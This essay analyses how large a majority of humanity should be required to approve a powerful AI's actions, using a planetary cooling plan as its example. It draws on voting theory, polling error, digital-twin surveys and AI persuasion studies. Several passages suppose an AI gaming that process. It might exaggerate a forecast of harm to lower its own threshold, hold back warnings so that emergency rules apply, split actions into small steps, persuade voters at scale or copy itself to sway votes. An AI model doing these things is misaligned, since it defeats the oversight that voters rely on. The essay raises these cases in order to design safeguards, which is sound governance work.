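Among 8 billion people, giving each person a veto fails just as requiring unanimity does, because someone will always block the plan. Bouton and colleagues suggest passing a plan if a majority votes yes and no more than a fixed number of people veto it. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this rule would combine the evidence about as well as one that lets a single veto block the plan.

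A world vote on this model might let people choose "yes", "no" or "strong objection", and pass a plan if more than half say yes and no more than 1% object strongly. A plan with 55% yes, 44.5% no and 0.5% strong objections would pass, although a 99% threshold would block it. People with mild doubts could then be honest about them. But a hold-out could choose "strong objection" as easily as a farmer who fears drought, so the 1% limit would have to allow for both hold-outs and people the plan would really hurt.

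The assumption that voters share a goal fits some AI decisions better than others. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a plan that might kill everyone, so a vote on whether a plan could do that is mostly about facts. A vote on cooling the planet also reflects who would gain and who would lose. The ballot could ask separately whether the plan will do what the AI claims and whether the voter wants it, but people who dislike the plan would be tempted to answer no to both.

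The assumption that voters have independent evidence fits least well. In the experiments, each student drew a separate ball, but billions of voters would mostly be looking at the same few pieces of evidence.

The theory of strategic voting also assumes that people think carefully about when their own vote would matter. The students in Bonn had 50 rounds to learn to do this, with feedback after each, and many still voted according to their own evidence. People voting once on an AI's plan would probably do so even more often. If so, a high threshold is less likely to let dangerous plans through than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model suggests, and more likely to block safe ones.

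Talking before the vote can help by letting people share their evidence. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the jury models to include discussion and mistrials, in which a divided jury convicts nobody and the case can be tried again. Unanimity can work well with either, but discussion brings out everyone's evidence only if the jurors want nearly the same thing. People with a veto and different aims have reasons to withhold evidence. Bouton and colleagues give the example of the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Some of the main actors had alarming intelligence about preparations for it, but that intelligence did not reach the Security Council when it made key decisions.

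A panel of safety reviewers who each test the AI's plan with their own data would fit the model much better than a world vote, but it would have to be fairly large. Suppose each reviewer is right 70% of the time and R is one million. The quota formula then requires a lead of 17 votes, so a panel of nine could never approve a plan. A panel of 17 would have to be unanimous, which would happen for a safe plan about once in 430 attempts. With 101 reviewers, 59 yes votes would be enough, and a safe plan would pass more than 99% of the time.

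## How should the threshold rise with the stakes?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave two rules for setting majorities in *The Social Contract* (1762; the chapter is titled *Voting* in the Standard Ebooks edition). The graver the question, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity. The winning margin may shrink as a question becomes more urgent, down to a single vote when people must decide at once. He thought the first rule suited laws, the second suited practical affairs, and combining them gave the best majority. He did not say how to combine them, and a powerful AI might propose many things that are both grave and urgent.

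Rousseau's chapter doesn't explain why graver questions need more agreement either. He held that citizens vote on whether a law matches the general will, so a person who is outvoted only learns that she was mistaken. But an outvoted farmer can also lose the monsoon rain her crops need. Two formulas that count such losses give better reasons for his first rule and show when it fails.

### Two ways to calculate a threshold

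The first formula compares winners with losers. Let g be what each supporter gains if a proposal passes and l what each opponent loses, both measured against what happens if it fails. If a share s of people support the proposal, its average effect per person is

sg − (1 − s)l.

This is positive when s is greater than l/(g + l), so that is the threshold.

The second formula comes from the worked example of Buchanan and Tullock's method, where 1 − q = √(d/E). E is the harm a person expects when almost anyone can make the group act, and d is the time and effort needed to reach agreement under the same lax rule. This table gives illustrative figures for how large the stakes must be to justify each threshold.

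| Threshold | Loss per opponent if each supporter gains 1 | Harm E in the cost model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4d |
| 80% | 4 | 25d |
| 90% | 9 | 100d |
| 95% | 19 | 400d |
| 99% | 99 | 10,000d |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,000,000d |

If an AI doubles the scale of a plan, so that every gain and loss doubles, the first formula gives the same threshold. In the second, E doubles, which raises a threshold of 80% to about 86% if d stays the same. But d includes the benefits that people miss while they negotiate, and if those double too, the threshold stays at 80%. So a plan needs a higher threshold if its losses are heavy compared with its gains, or if people can take their time, but not just because it is big.

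*Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* calls it well established that protecting minorities efficiently means fitting the threshold to how strongly people feel on each side, which is the idea behind the first formula. But l and g are averages that a yes-or-no ballot can't reveal. If 99 out of 100 opponents would each lose 1 and the last would lose 2,000, the average loss is about 21 and the threshold is about 95%, although nearly all the opponents have as little at stake as the supporters.

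### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The first formula measures gains and losses against inaction, so the threshold falls when inaction gets worse. Suppose a cooling plan would leave each supporter 1 unit better off than today and each opponent 99 units worse off. If the climate would otherwise stay as it is, the plan needs 99% support. If warming would otherwise harm everyone, the plan spares both groups that harm, so supporters gain more, opponents lose less, and the threshold drops below 99%.

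| Harm to everyone if the AI does nothing | Gain per supporter | Loss per opponent | Threshold (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 10 | 11 | 89 | 89% |
| 25 | 26 | 74 | 74% |
| 40 | 41 | 59 | 59% |
| 49 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The plan has the same effect on its opponents' farms in every row. Only the alternative changes, and that moves the threshold from near-unanimity to a simple majority. If warming would harm only the supporters, the threshold would fall less. A harm of 49 to them alone gives a threshold of 99/149, or about 66%.

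Weitzman noted that in some scenarios too little cooling could be riskier than too much, which would reverse the assumption behind his 75% rule. An AI that judges how harmful inaction would be can therefore lower its own threshold. In the table, each extra unit of forecast harm lowers the threshold by one percentage point, so exaggerating a famine forecast by 25 units lowers a 99% threshold to 74%.

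### Actions that nobody can undo

A failed vote on a permanent change usually leaves people free to vote again later, when they know more. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, worked out how this affects the best threshold. In their model, a group votes on a project that can run for two periods. The project costs each person c per period and is worth 1 to the people it suits. In the main case, each person has an even chance of being suited in each period. At the first vote, people know whether the project suits them now but not whether it will suit them later. If they approve it, it stays in place for both periods, and if they reject it, they vote again at the start of the second.

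Suppose a bad project has a cost of 0.8. A person it suits gains 0.2 now and expects to lose 0.3 later, so overall she expects to lose 0.1. She would do best if nobody ever built it. But under simple majority rule in a large group, a rejected project has about an even chance of passing next time, so if it is rejected now she expects to lose 0.15. She therefore votes yes now, because she gets the 0.2 first and expects to lose only 0.1 overall.

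A good project with a cost of 0.2 has the opposite problem. A person it doesn't suit loses 0.2 now and expects to gain 0.3 later, so approving it is worth 0.1 to her. Waiting is worth 0.15, because the project may well pass next time without costing her anything now, so she votes no. Under a high threshold, a rejected project has almost no chance of returning. She then compares approving it with getting nothing, and both people vote in the way that is better for the group.

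In this model, simple majority is the best rule if there is no second vote and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Adding a second vote raises the best threshold to between 63.6% and about two-thirds, and makes simple majority the worst rule, worse even than unanimity.

That ranking depends on the model leaving out bargaining. Its voters can't pay one another or redraft the project, so a strict rule never leads to months of haggling. In the worked example of the cost model, which includes haggling, a rule that was too strict did far more damage than one that was too lax. The figure of about two-thirds doesn't transfer to a world vote either. Among billions of people with independent, even chances, opinion would split almost exactly in half, so every threshold clearly above one half would block the same projects. The result supports requiring more than a simple majority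 for permanent changes, but it gives no reason to choose 99% over 70%.

The best threshold also depends on how much people can expect to learn. It falls towards simple majority as people's present interests become a better guide to their future ones. A farmer who doesn't know whether cooling will weaken her monsoon has good reason to want a high threshold until climate models improve. Someone who believes that humans should not alter the sky will probably think the same in ten years, so she has less reason to wait.

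Being able to cancel a project later justifies a lower threshold only if the project is easier to stop than it was to start. Messner and Polborn found that the best threshold in a group of 51 rose from 34 votes to 37 as cancelling became more likely to be possible. This happened because in their model it takes the same supermajority to cancel a project as to start one.

### Steering and ruling out

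Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the AI similarly needs less consensus to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. The narrower the future it would steer towards, the more consensus it needs, and it should be easier to oppose a wish than to create agreement on it. Yudkowsky gives the example of distant future selves who will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That may not justify urging people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

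The same reasoning applies to votes. Banning one dangerous particle leaves thousands of other cooling plans open, and people can lift the ban if it turns out to be a mistake. Fixing the Earth's temperature permanently rules out every other temperature. But people can describe almost any action as preventing something. An AI that fixes the temperature also prevents warming, so the test has to be how many options remain afterwards, however people describe the proposal.

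Weitzman's assembly needs 75% of the votes to raise the level of cooling and 25% to lower it, so the level settles where a quarter of people think it is already enough. He proved that this level minimises total losses if everyone minds each unit of excess three times as much as each unit of shortfall. If people's preferred amounts of cooling were spread evenly between zero and 1°C, a 75% rule would settle at 0.25°C, a 90% rule at 0.1°C and a 99% rule at 0.01°C. Under the 99% rule, where 1% of the votes can lower the level, the most reluctant 1% of humanity would in effect choose it.

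### Thresholds that depend on the proposal

Some economists have designed rules that set a different threshold for each proposal. *Flexible Majority Rules*, by Erlenmaier and Gersbach, introduced the idea for public projects. *Semi-flexible majority rules for public good provision* (Gersbach and Tejada, 2024) describes one version, in which people vote in rounds on increasing levels of spending. Each level needs more votes than the last, from a single vote up to unanimity. If a level falls short, the last approved level stands.

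With nine people and nine levels of cooling, level 1 needs one vote, level 2 needs two, and so on. If six people want a lot of cooling and three want little, the six win every round through level 6 but lose at level 7, which needs seven votes. When there are only two kinds of people and the levels are spaced correctly, this procedure finds the level with the highest total welfare.

It also lets one person make a small change that everyone else opposes or, near the top of the scale, block a change that everyone else wants. The usual fix is to raise every threshold below one half to a bare majority, but this gives up some of the welfare. Gersbach and Tejada keep the full benefit by adding a second round of votes in which only a majority can approve a final level, although a minority's choice may still stand if no majority forms. When there are three or more kinds of people, no procedure that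 is safe from dishonest voting can always find the best level.

A threshold that rises with the stakes works most easily when a proposal's size is a number that anyone can look up. Nebraska's legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by simple majority, but larger increases, of up to 5%, need a three-quarters majority. *Debt-sensitive Majority Rules* (Becker, Gersbach and Grimm, 2010) studies a rule under which a parliament needs a larger majority to approve a larger public debt.

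The threshold can also depend on how unevenly a proposal treats people. *Dividing resources by flexible majority rules* (Gersbach, 2004) considers a rule under which the required majority grows with the largest gap between any two people's shares. If people are patient enough, the result is an efficient and even division. Such a rule would reward an AI for drafting proposals that treat people more evenly. A cooling plan that left one region much worse off than the others might need 95% of the vote, while the same plan with compensation for that region might need only 75%.

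### A schedule for cooling the planet

Three versions of the cooling plan show a possible schedule of thresholds. The first is a trial that releases a small amount of particles over one area for a few months. The second is a global programme in which the AI must keep replacing the particles. If the AI stopped, the cooling would fade within a couple of years, as it did after Mount Pinatubo erupted. The third is a giant shade in orbit that nobody could take down. Every figure is illustrative, and the protected rights apply in all three cases.

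| Proposal | Assumed loss per opponent if each supporter gains 1 | Votes needed to start | Votes needed to cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reversible trial | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Reversible global programme | 9 | 90% | 10% at first, about 30% later |
| Irreversible shade | 99 | 99%, in two votes five years apart | Impossible |

The same formula, with the sides exchanged, gives the thresholds for cutting back. At the start of the global programme, each person who wants less cooling would gain 9 from a cut and each person who wants it to continue would lose 1, so a cut needs 1/10 of the votes. Ten years later, farmers may have planted crops that depend on the cooler climate. If each person who wants the cooling to continue would now lose 4 from a cut, the threshold rises to 4/13, or about 31%. Because a sudden stop is dangerous, each vote should authorise only a gradual reduction.

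The second vote on the shade gives people time to learn, which is why waiting is valuable in Messner and Polborn's model, but it would also delay a good plan by five years. The 99% threshold would probably amount to a ban, since far more than 1% of people seem likely to object to any permanent change to the sky. A ban is reasonable as long as a reversible programme can achieve much the same result, but bad if nothing else would work.

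The trial is the weakest part of the schedule. Its low threshold is justified because the trial is too small to harm anyone's harvest, but it may also be too small to show what a global programme would do to the monsoon. People would learn how the particles behave but would have to vote on the second stage without knowing who would lose rain.

### Emergencies

Both formulas support Rousseau's second rule. A worsening crisis lowers the threshold in the first by raising the cost of inaction, and in the second by raising the cost of each extra week of negotiation. If a drought made delay 25 times as costly, the global programme's threshold would fall from 90% to 50%.

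A lower threshold for emergencies gives an AI a reason to find emergencies. It might also withhold an early warning until it was too late for an ordinary vote. One safeguard is to make emergency powers temporary. A simple majority could authorise one season's particles, which would fall out of the sky on their own, and renewal would need the usual 90%. The AI could also lose access to the emergency rule if its records showed that it had known about the danger for months.

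An emergency threshold doesn't help, however low it is, if the AI must act within a week and a worldwide vote takes six weeks. People would have to vote beforehand on what the AI may do if a measurable event occurs, such as a region's harvest falling 30% below its ten-year average. They could debate these plans without time pressure and approve them under the ordinary threshold. The plans would cover only the emergencies that somebody had thought of. In any other emergency, the AI would have to wait for a vote, despite the harm caused by the delay.

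Actions that are both urgent and permanent remain the hardest cases. Rousseau's two rules conflict, and the temporary safeguard doesn't help because the action is permanent. The gain–loss formula still gives an answer, but it relies on a forecast of what would happen without the action, made in a hurry and possibly by the AI proposing to act. A cautious schedule would keep the 99% rule for permanent actions even in emergencies, even though it will sometimes block the only remedy.

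### Large actions in small steps

A schedule that sets lower thresholds for smaller actions gives people a reason to divide large ones. If a change of 0.1°C counts as small and needs 60%, an AI could reach 1°C through ten such votes, although a single proposal for 1°C would need 90%. A fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, because every step needs the same share of votes.

In the flexible procedure with nine people, the threshold depends on the level the group would move to, so level 7 needs seven votes whether the group starts from level 6 or from zero. The cooling schedule could work the same way if every proposal were measured against the climate before the programme began. The tenth step of 0.1°C would then need 90%.

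Decisions that add up to serious harm are harder to catch when they differ in kind. An AI might divert a river one year, introduce a new crop the next and then close a port. Each proposal might be approved as ordinary business, even though together they could make a district unlivable. Somebody would have to keep a running total of the AI's effects on each place, just as a limit on personal risk has to cover everything the AI does in a year.

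Dividing an action into steps can also be sensible, because people can see the effects of the first 0.1°C before they approve the second. A schedule should therefore allow small steps without lowering the threshold for them.

An AI can also bring back a rejected plan with a few changes. When Messner and Polborn let the two votes have different thresholds, the best first threshold was close to simple majority, and the best second one was at least 63.6%. A plan that has already failed once should therefore face a stricter test, which would discourage an AI from resubmitting it until people tire of voting. But Messner and Polborn doubted that such a rule could work in most real cases, because nobody can determine objectively whether a proposal is new or a reworked version of an old one. That judgement is even harder when an AI can rewrite a plan in seconds.

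### Who rates the stakes

Somebody has to decide whether a proposal needs 60%, 90% or 99% approval. Messner and Polborn use a single threshold for all projects because they think tying the threshold to the type of project in a constitution would lead to "conflicts of interpretation". Supporters would call a plan a trial to get a lower threshold, and opponents would call it irreversible to get a higher one.

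Putting a plan in too low a class can do more harm than putting it in too high a class. Suppose a plan has 92% support but belongs in the 99% class, because each opponent loses 99 for every 1 that a supporter gains. If raters put it in the 90% class, it passes, and people lose an average of 7 each. If the plan instead belongs in the 90% class, because each opponent loses only 9, and raters put it in the 99% class, it fails, and people miss an average gain of 0.2 each. The first loss is 35 times the second. Raters who are unsure should therefore choose the higher class, unless they expect to make the second mistake much more often.

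Measurable triggers would leave less to argue about in deciding which class a plan belongs in. The class could depend on how long the effects last after the AI stops, how many people they reach and how much the worst-off person loses. A panel would still have to estimate these figures, and it shouldn't accept them unchecked from the AI proposing the plan. Voters could also be allowed to move a plan up a class if, say, 5% of them asked, much as a group of Texas landowners can raise the threshold for a zoning change. But hold-outs would use that power too. It would be safer to let voters move plans only from the 60% class to the 90% class, where that 5% would still need allies to block a plan. In the 99% class, they could block it by themselves.

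If everyone votes on the class of each plan, the thresholds might end up too low. A seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute (2017) describes an experiment, presented by Alex Possajennikov, in which people chose a voting threshold before they knew whether they would gain or lose. They chose more extreme thresholds when the possible gains and losses were more lopsided, as they should have. But they stayed too close to simple majority and lost a good deal as a result. They also changed their choices in response to differences that didn't affect the best threshold.

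### Harms too large to price

The formulas need a number for every loss, but people would not agree on a number for some losses. If each opponent stands to lose a million times what each supporter gains, the threshold is about 99.9999%, and just over 8,000 people out of 8 billion can block the plan. If an opponent says that no gain to others could outweigh her loss, the threshold is 100%. Anyone who sincerely puts an infinite value on an unaltered sky could then veto cooling, and anyone could claim to value it that way. The protected rights solve part of this problem, because under them nobody has to decide how much comfort for others would outweigh a person's life.

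The gain–loss formula doesn't help when a plan risks a catastrophe that would kill supporters and opponents alike, because both sides have the same thing to lose and disagree mainly about how likely it is. The vote then matters only as evidence of that likelihood, and its strength as evidence depends on the size of the lead and on how many voters rely on the same source.

A limit on the risk itself would have to come before any vote. The limit can't be zero, because inaction may be dangerous too. If a cooling plan has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending civilisation and unchecked warming has a one-in-1,000 chance, refusing the plan multiplies the danger by ten. One possible rule is that the AI may propose a plan only if independent reviewers find that the total chance of catastrophe would be no higher than if the AI did nothing. But the reviewers' errors could easily be larger than the risk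 they are trying to measure, because they have no past cases to check a one-in-10,000 estimate against, as they would for a forecast that harvests will fall by a tenth.

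## Whose agreement counts, how is it measured, and who can change the rule?

A rule that requires 99% or 99.9% agreement needs a way to count it, and counting errors can exceed the dissent the rule allows. A world vote on every proposal would be slow, so an AI might ask a random sample of people instead.

### What a sample can show

Suppose the AI asks n people drawn at random from all of humanity, and none objects. If a share d of humanity objects, the chance of this result is (1 − d)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when d equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. For samples of more than 30 people, d is then close to 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. The AI can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of humanity objects.

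| Threshold q | People to ask, with no objections |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Showing that fewer than 0.1% of people object requires a sample of about 3,000 people with no objections. With one objection, the sample must be about 4,700. The test also blocks many plans that meet the threshold. If only 0.05% of humanity objects, half of what a 99.9% rule allows, a sample of 3,000 will include at least one objector 78% of the time.

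A random sample of the world's population can easily miss small peoples. It would need about 24,000 respondents to have a 95% chance of including even one member of a people of one million.

The arithmetic also assumes that everyone in the sample answers. If 1% never reply, they may all be objectors, so nobody can show that dissent is below 0.1%.

### People who say yes to everything

Some people who do answer a survey don't tell the truth. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They counted respondents as bogus for, among other things, taking the survey several times or approving of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of samples in which people signed themselves up, but 1% of each of two panels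 that pollsters recruited from random home addresses. They tended to say yes on almost any subject. For example, 78% approved of President Trump and 84% approved of his predecessor's health care law.

The problem may be worse in polls that anyone can join. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 American adults four trap questions in November 2024. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented. Eighteen per cent said yes to at least one question.

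If a share b of the sample is bogus and 80% of those people say yes to any question, measured support can't rise above 1 − 0.2b. If the question is "Do you object?", the same habit produces false objections, and the ceiling drops to 1 − 0.8b. These are illustrative results for a plan that every genuine respondent supports:

| Bogus share of the sample | Measured support if the question is "Do you agree?" | Measured support if the question is "Do you object?" |
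|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| 6% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| 18% | 96.4% | 85.6% |

If 18% of answers were bogus, a 99% rule would block every plan, however popular, and changing the wording of the question would move the result by almost 11 points. Even the best panels couldn't show 99.9% support. Thresholds above roughly 95% may therefore be out of reach for ordinary online polls. The same share of bogus answers would inflate support below 80%, so a plan with 50% support would appear to have about 55%.

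Mercer tested three ways of screening out bogus respondents. One dropped everyone who fell for a trap question, which cut the share who said yes to at least ten of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. Another kept only people whose names and addresses matched voter records. It removed 64% of the sample and raised that share to 12%, because people who refused to give their names were less likely to be bogus than people who agreed. A world vote that required people to identify themselves might also lose honest voters, including dissidents with good reason to hide.

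Bogus answers distort figures for minorities the most. Kennedy and colleagues found that 30% of bogus respondents called themselves Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. Suppose a sample of 10,000 has 600 bogus respondents, and a tenth of those claim to belong to a minority that makes up 1% of the population. The sample then contains 94 genuine members of the minority and 60 false ones. A rule that requires agreement within each group would partly depend on the opinions of people outside the group.

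An official ballot would leave out paid survey-takers, but voters make mistakes too. If one voter in 200 ticks the wrong box, a 99.9% threshold is impossible to reach.

### Predicting answers instead of asking

Modelled agreement avoids survey noise because nobody has to answer anything. To test how well it works, researchers have given a language model a person's profile, and often their past answers, and asked it to respond as that person would. They call the result a digital twin or persona.

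*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports how closely such predictions matched individuals across 164 outcomes. Random answers scored 0.629. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, one given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and one given a full profile scored 0.748. Most of the improvement over random answers came from predicting how people in general answer, and the full profile added only 0.014.

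An AI that measures agreement by recording each person's most likely answer can miss dissent, which matters a great deal for near-unanimous thresholds. Suppose 97% of the world's 8 billion people support a plan, and the AI's data doesn't distinguish the objectors from the supporters. Each person's most likely answer is then yes, so the AI will report unanimous agreement even though 240 million people object.

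Researchers can correct such totals. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that a language model can be calibrated to give unbiased estimates for a population, but that predicting one person's answer is fundamentally difficult. People with the same demographic profile look identical to the model, and the same person may answer differently from day to day. A corrected total might be good enough to check whether a threshold has been met, but it can't establish that a particular farmer consents to losing her water, which is what a protected right requires.

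The errors are also uneven across people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) simulated distrust of the health care system and found that the twins' answers varied less than real people's. It also warns that models have difficulty reproducing extreme answers and minority attitudes. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that a persona can give plausible answers and still get subgroup patterns wrong. Better models may narrow these gaps, but the people who decide whether a plan reaches 99% are mostly outliers, whom the models predict worst.

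In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a system that builds a small model of each person's preferences, picks some of these models as a jury, has them rank an AI's possible decisions and applies a voting rule to the rankings to choose what the AI does. In her trial with simulated people from different centuries, changing either the jury's members or the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. Whoever picks the jury therefore has much of the power that a threshold is supposed to spread among everyone.

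Freedman mainly worries that a model of people's values will go out of date. She argues that if researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and aligned it with their own values, people today would find those values repressive, and the AI would have held back moral change. Her system adds new jurors as opinions shift, so someone has to keep asking real people what they think.

### An AI that can win the votes it needs

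A real vote avoids these prediction errors but gives the AI a reason to campaign. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions an average of 13.9 points more than a chat about another topic did. Champion debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching.

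Of the people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. If an AI could do as well in a world vote without losing any supporters, a plan with 90.4% support before the campaign would pass a 95% rule, and one with 98.1% would pass a 99% rule. These persuasion rates are probably too high for the cooling plan. Hackenburg and colleagues studied volunteers discussing British policies, on topics the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Someone who expects to lose her harvest would be harder to persuade.

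The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A voting rule could impose the same limits on an AI that proposes a plan, but the AI could still argue as well as a champion debater with billions of people at once.

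When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that held a vote right after its campaign would therefore be counting mostly temporary support. Holding a second vote a year later would filter out much of that support, as long as the AI couldn't repeat the campaign in between.

Not all persuasion is manipulation. A farmer who learns that the plan would compensate her for lost rain has a good reason to change her vote. A rule could forbid the AI that proposes a plan from discussing it privately with voters and require it to answer questions in public, where opponents can check its claims. This rule would not stop others from using persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most capable systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for.

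### States, persons and copies

A percentage also means little until someone decides who is counted. If each of the 193 United Nations member states had one vote, a 95% rule would require 184 of them to agree. The ten smallest states, with fewer than half a million people in total, could then block any decision, but the nine most populous, with more than half of the world's people, could not. Counting people instead would remove this distortion, but governments would still run the polling stations, and some would not let their citizens vote freely. Requiring agreement from both states and people would give a veto to every group that could block either vote.

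*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* counts everyone affected by an AI system as a stakeholder and accepts that some groups may deserve more weight than others on a given question. It suggests setting those weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. The council would then need a way to choose its members and a rule for its own votes.

Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that may have interests of their own, would make the electorate even harder to define. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom observe that software is quick and easy to copy, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries.

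If every copy of a mind had a vote, copies could easily block proposals under a 99% threshold. About 81 million of them could stop a proposal that all 8 billion humans supported. A mind that copied itself once a day, and whose copies did the same, would pass that number in 27 days. Forcing through a plan that every human opposed would take 792 billion copies. A high threshold therefore gives humans some protection against copies made to force a plan through, but it doesn't prevent copies from blocking one.

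One remedy is to fix the list of voters on a certain date, though this would also exclude people who come of age later. Another is to give all the copies of one mind a single vote to share. That seems fair while the copies are identical, but less so after they have lived separately for ten years. Refusing votes to digital minds would protect humans, but humans might then rule permanently over minds that may matter as much as ours.

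### Voting rules for AI institutions

Few proposals for real decisions about AI give a numerical threshold for agreement. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, counts more than 133,000 signatories. That is a large number for a petition, but about 0.002% of humanity.

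The statement sensibly leaves the question of fact to scientists and the question of what people want to everyone. It doesn't set a threshold for either or name anyone to judge when those thresholds are met. A 60% threshold for "strong public buy-in" would let superintelligence go ahead against the wishes of more than 3 billion people, while pollsters might never be able to confirm 99% support. Rost also cites researchers who argue that nobody may build superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole. Read literally, that is a unanimity rule, which would let a single person keep the ban in place forever.

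Exact voting rules are easier to find in older institutions. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, uses Intelsat, an organisation governments set up to run communications satellites, as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Under the Intelsat agreement that took effect in 1973, members' votes on its board depended mainly on how much they used the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40% of the total. If the board couldn't agree unanimously, a decision on substance needed the approval of either four or more governors with at least two-thirds of the voting weight, or all but three of the governors, whatever their weight.

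A bloc could therefore stop a decision only if it had more than a third of the weight and at least four governors. A large member could not block a decision alone, the way the United States can under the IMF's 85% rule, and neither could a handful of small members. This rule is useful for any body with unequal members, but Intelsat's board had a few dozen seats and its members chose to join. Countries outside a joint AGI project would have no vote on it, even though it might change their future as much as the members' future.

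A treaty has the same limitation because it binds only the states that agree to join it. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would restrict the training of powerful AI through a coalition led by the United States and China. But a coalition strong enough to stop others from building superintelligence might not need their consent.

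### Voting on how to vote

Someone has to choose the threshold. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that everyone would agree on the first rule, to avoid an endless series of votes about how to vote. In the chapter on unanimity that Econlib publishes, they argue that people might unanimously accept a rule that requires less than unanimity. Humanity is too large and divided to agree unanimously on such a rule.

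Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which rules would last once people were living under them, a more modest question than how people could agree on a rule at the start. They call a rule self-stable if it would survive a vote held under that same rule. If the rule requires s votes, this means that fewer than s people prefer any particular alternative to it.

One of their examples has ten voters. Four are cautious, each with a 1% chance of supporting any given change, and six are reformers, each with a 99% chance. The cautious voters do best if a change needs eight votes, and the reformers do best if it needs four. Anyone may propose a new rule, which must pass under the existing one.

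| Votes needed now | Who would change the rule | Do they have enough votes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten, to raise it | Yes |
| 4 | The four cautious voters, to raise it | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers, to lower it | Yes |
| 7 | The reformers to lower it, the cautious voters to raise it | No, neither group has seven |
| 8 | The six reformers, to lower it | No |
| 9 or 10 | All ten, to lower it | Yes |

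Only thresholds of seven and eight votes are self-stable. Suppose the group starts with simple majority, which takes six votes. The reformers use it to lower the requirement to four. The cautious voters then have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the reformers can't lower it again, so the group is left with a rule that six of its ten members want to change.

A group may also have no self-stable rule. In Barbera and Jackson's five-voter example, two voters can raise the requirement from two votes to three, and the other three can then lower it back to two.

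Many constitutions use a separate, stricter rule for amendments. Barbera and Jackson prove that a constitution requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity to change the voting rule is always stable in their model. But stability is a weak reason to prefer a constitution, and they say they aren't trying to show which constitutions are better. If changing the rule requires unanimity, anyone who benefits from a bad rule can keep it in place.

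A supermajority threshold can be undone if a smaller majority can change it. California used to require two-thirds of the vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55% by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4% of the vote. If an AI needed 99% agreement to act but 60% could change that rule, supporters of a plan with 60% behind it could lower the threshold and then pass the plan.

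Lowering a threshold should therefore take at least as many votes as the threshold itself. In Barbera and Jackson's model, that requirement is enough to protect the threshold once people know which side they are on, because any group large enough to change the rule could already pass its proposal without changing it.

If 95% of voters can remove a right from the list of protected rights, they can override it by first removing it and then voting for what it prohibited. But if nobody can amend the list, its mistakes will be permanent. A compromise would be to let a vote to remove a right take effect only after a delay of, say, 20 years, so that today's majority couldn't remove it to take something it wants now.

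### If the first decision is permanent

Barbera and Jackson assume that a society can keep voting. They mention exceptions, such as granting a professor tenure or declaring war, which a later vote can't simply reverse. Building a very powerful AI could be a much larger exception. If the AI enforced its original voting rule against every attempt to change it, the rule would last even if nobody still wanted it, and so would any error in the threshold, the list of rights or the electorate.

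Waiting until everyone agrees on a rule is unsafe, because any developer with enough money and skill can go ahead while no rule is in force. That is the far left of Buchanan and Tullock's curve, where one person's decision binds the whole group. A 90% rule that most people think is somewhat too low would be safer than having no rule while they argue about 95% and 99%.

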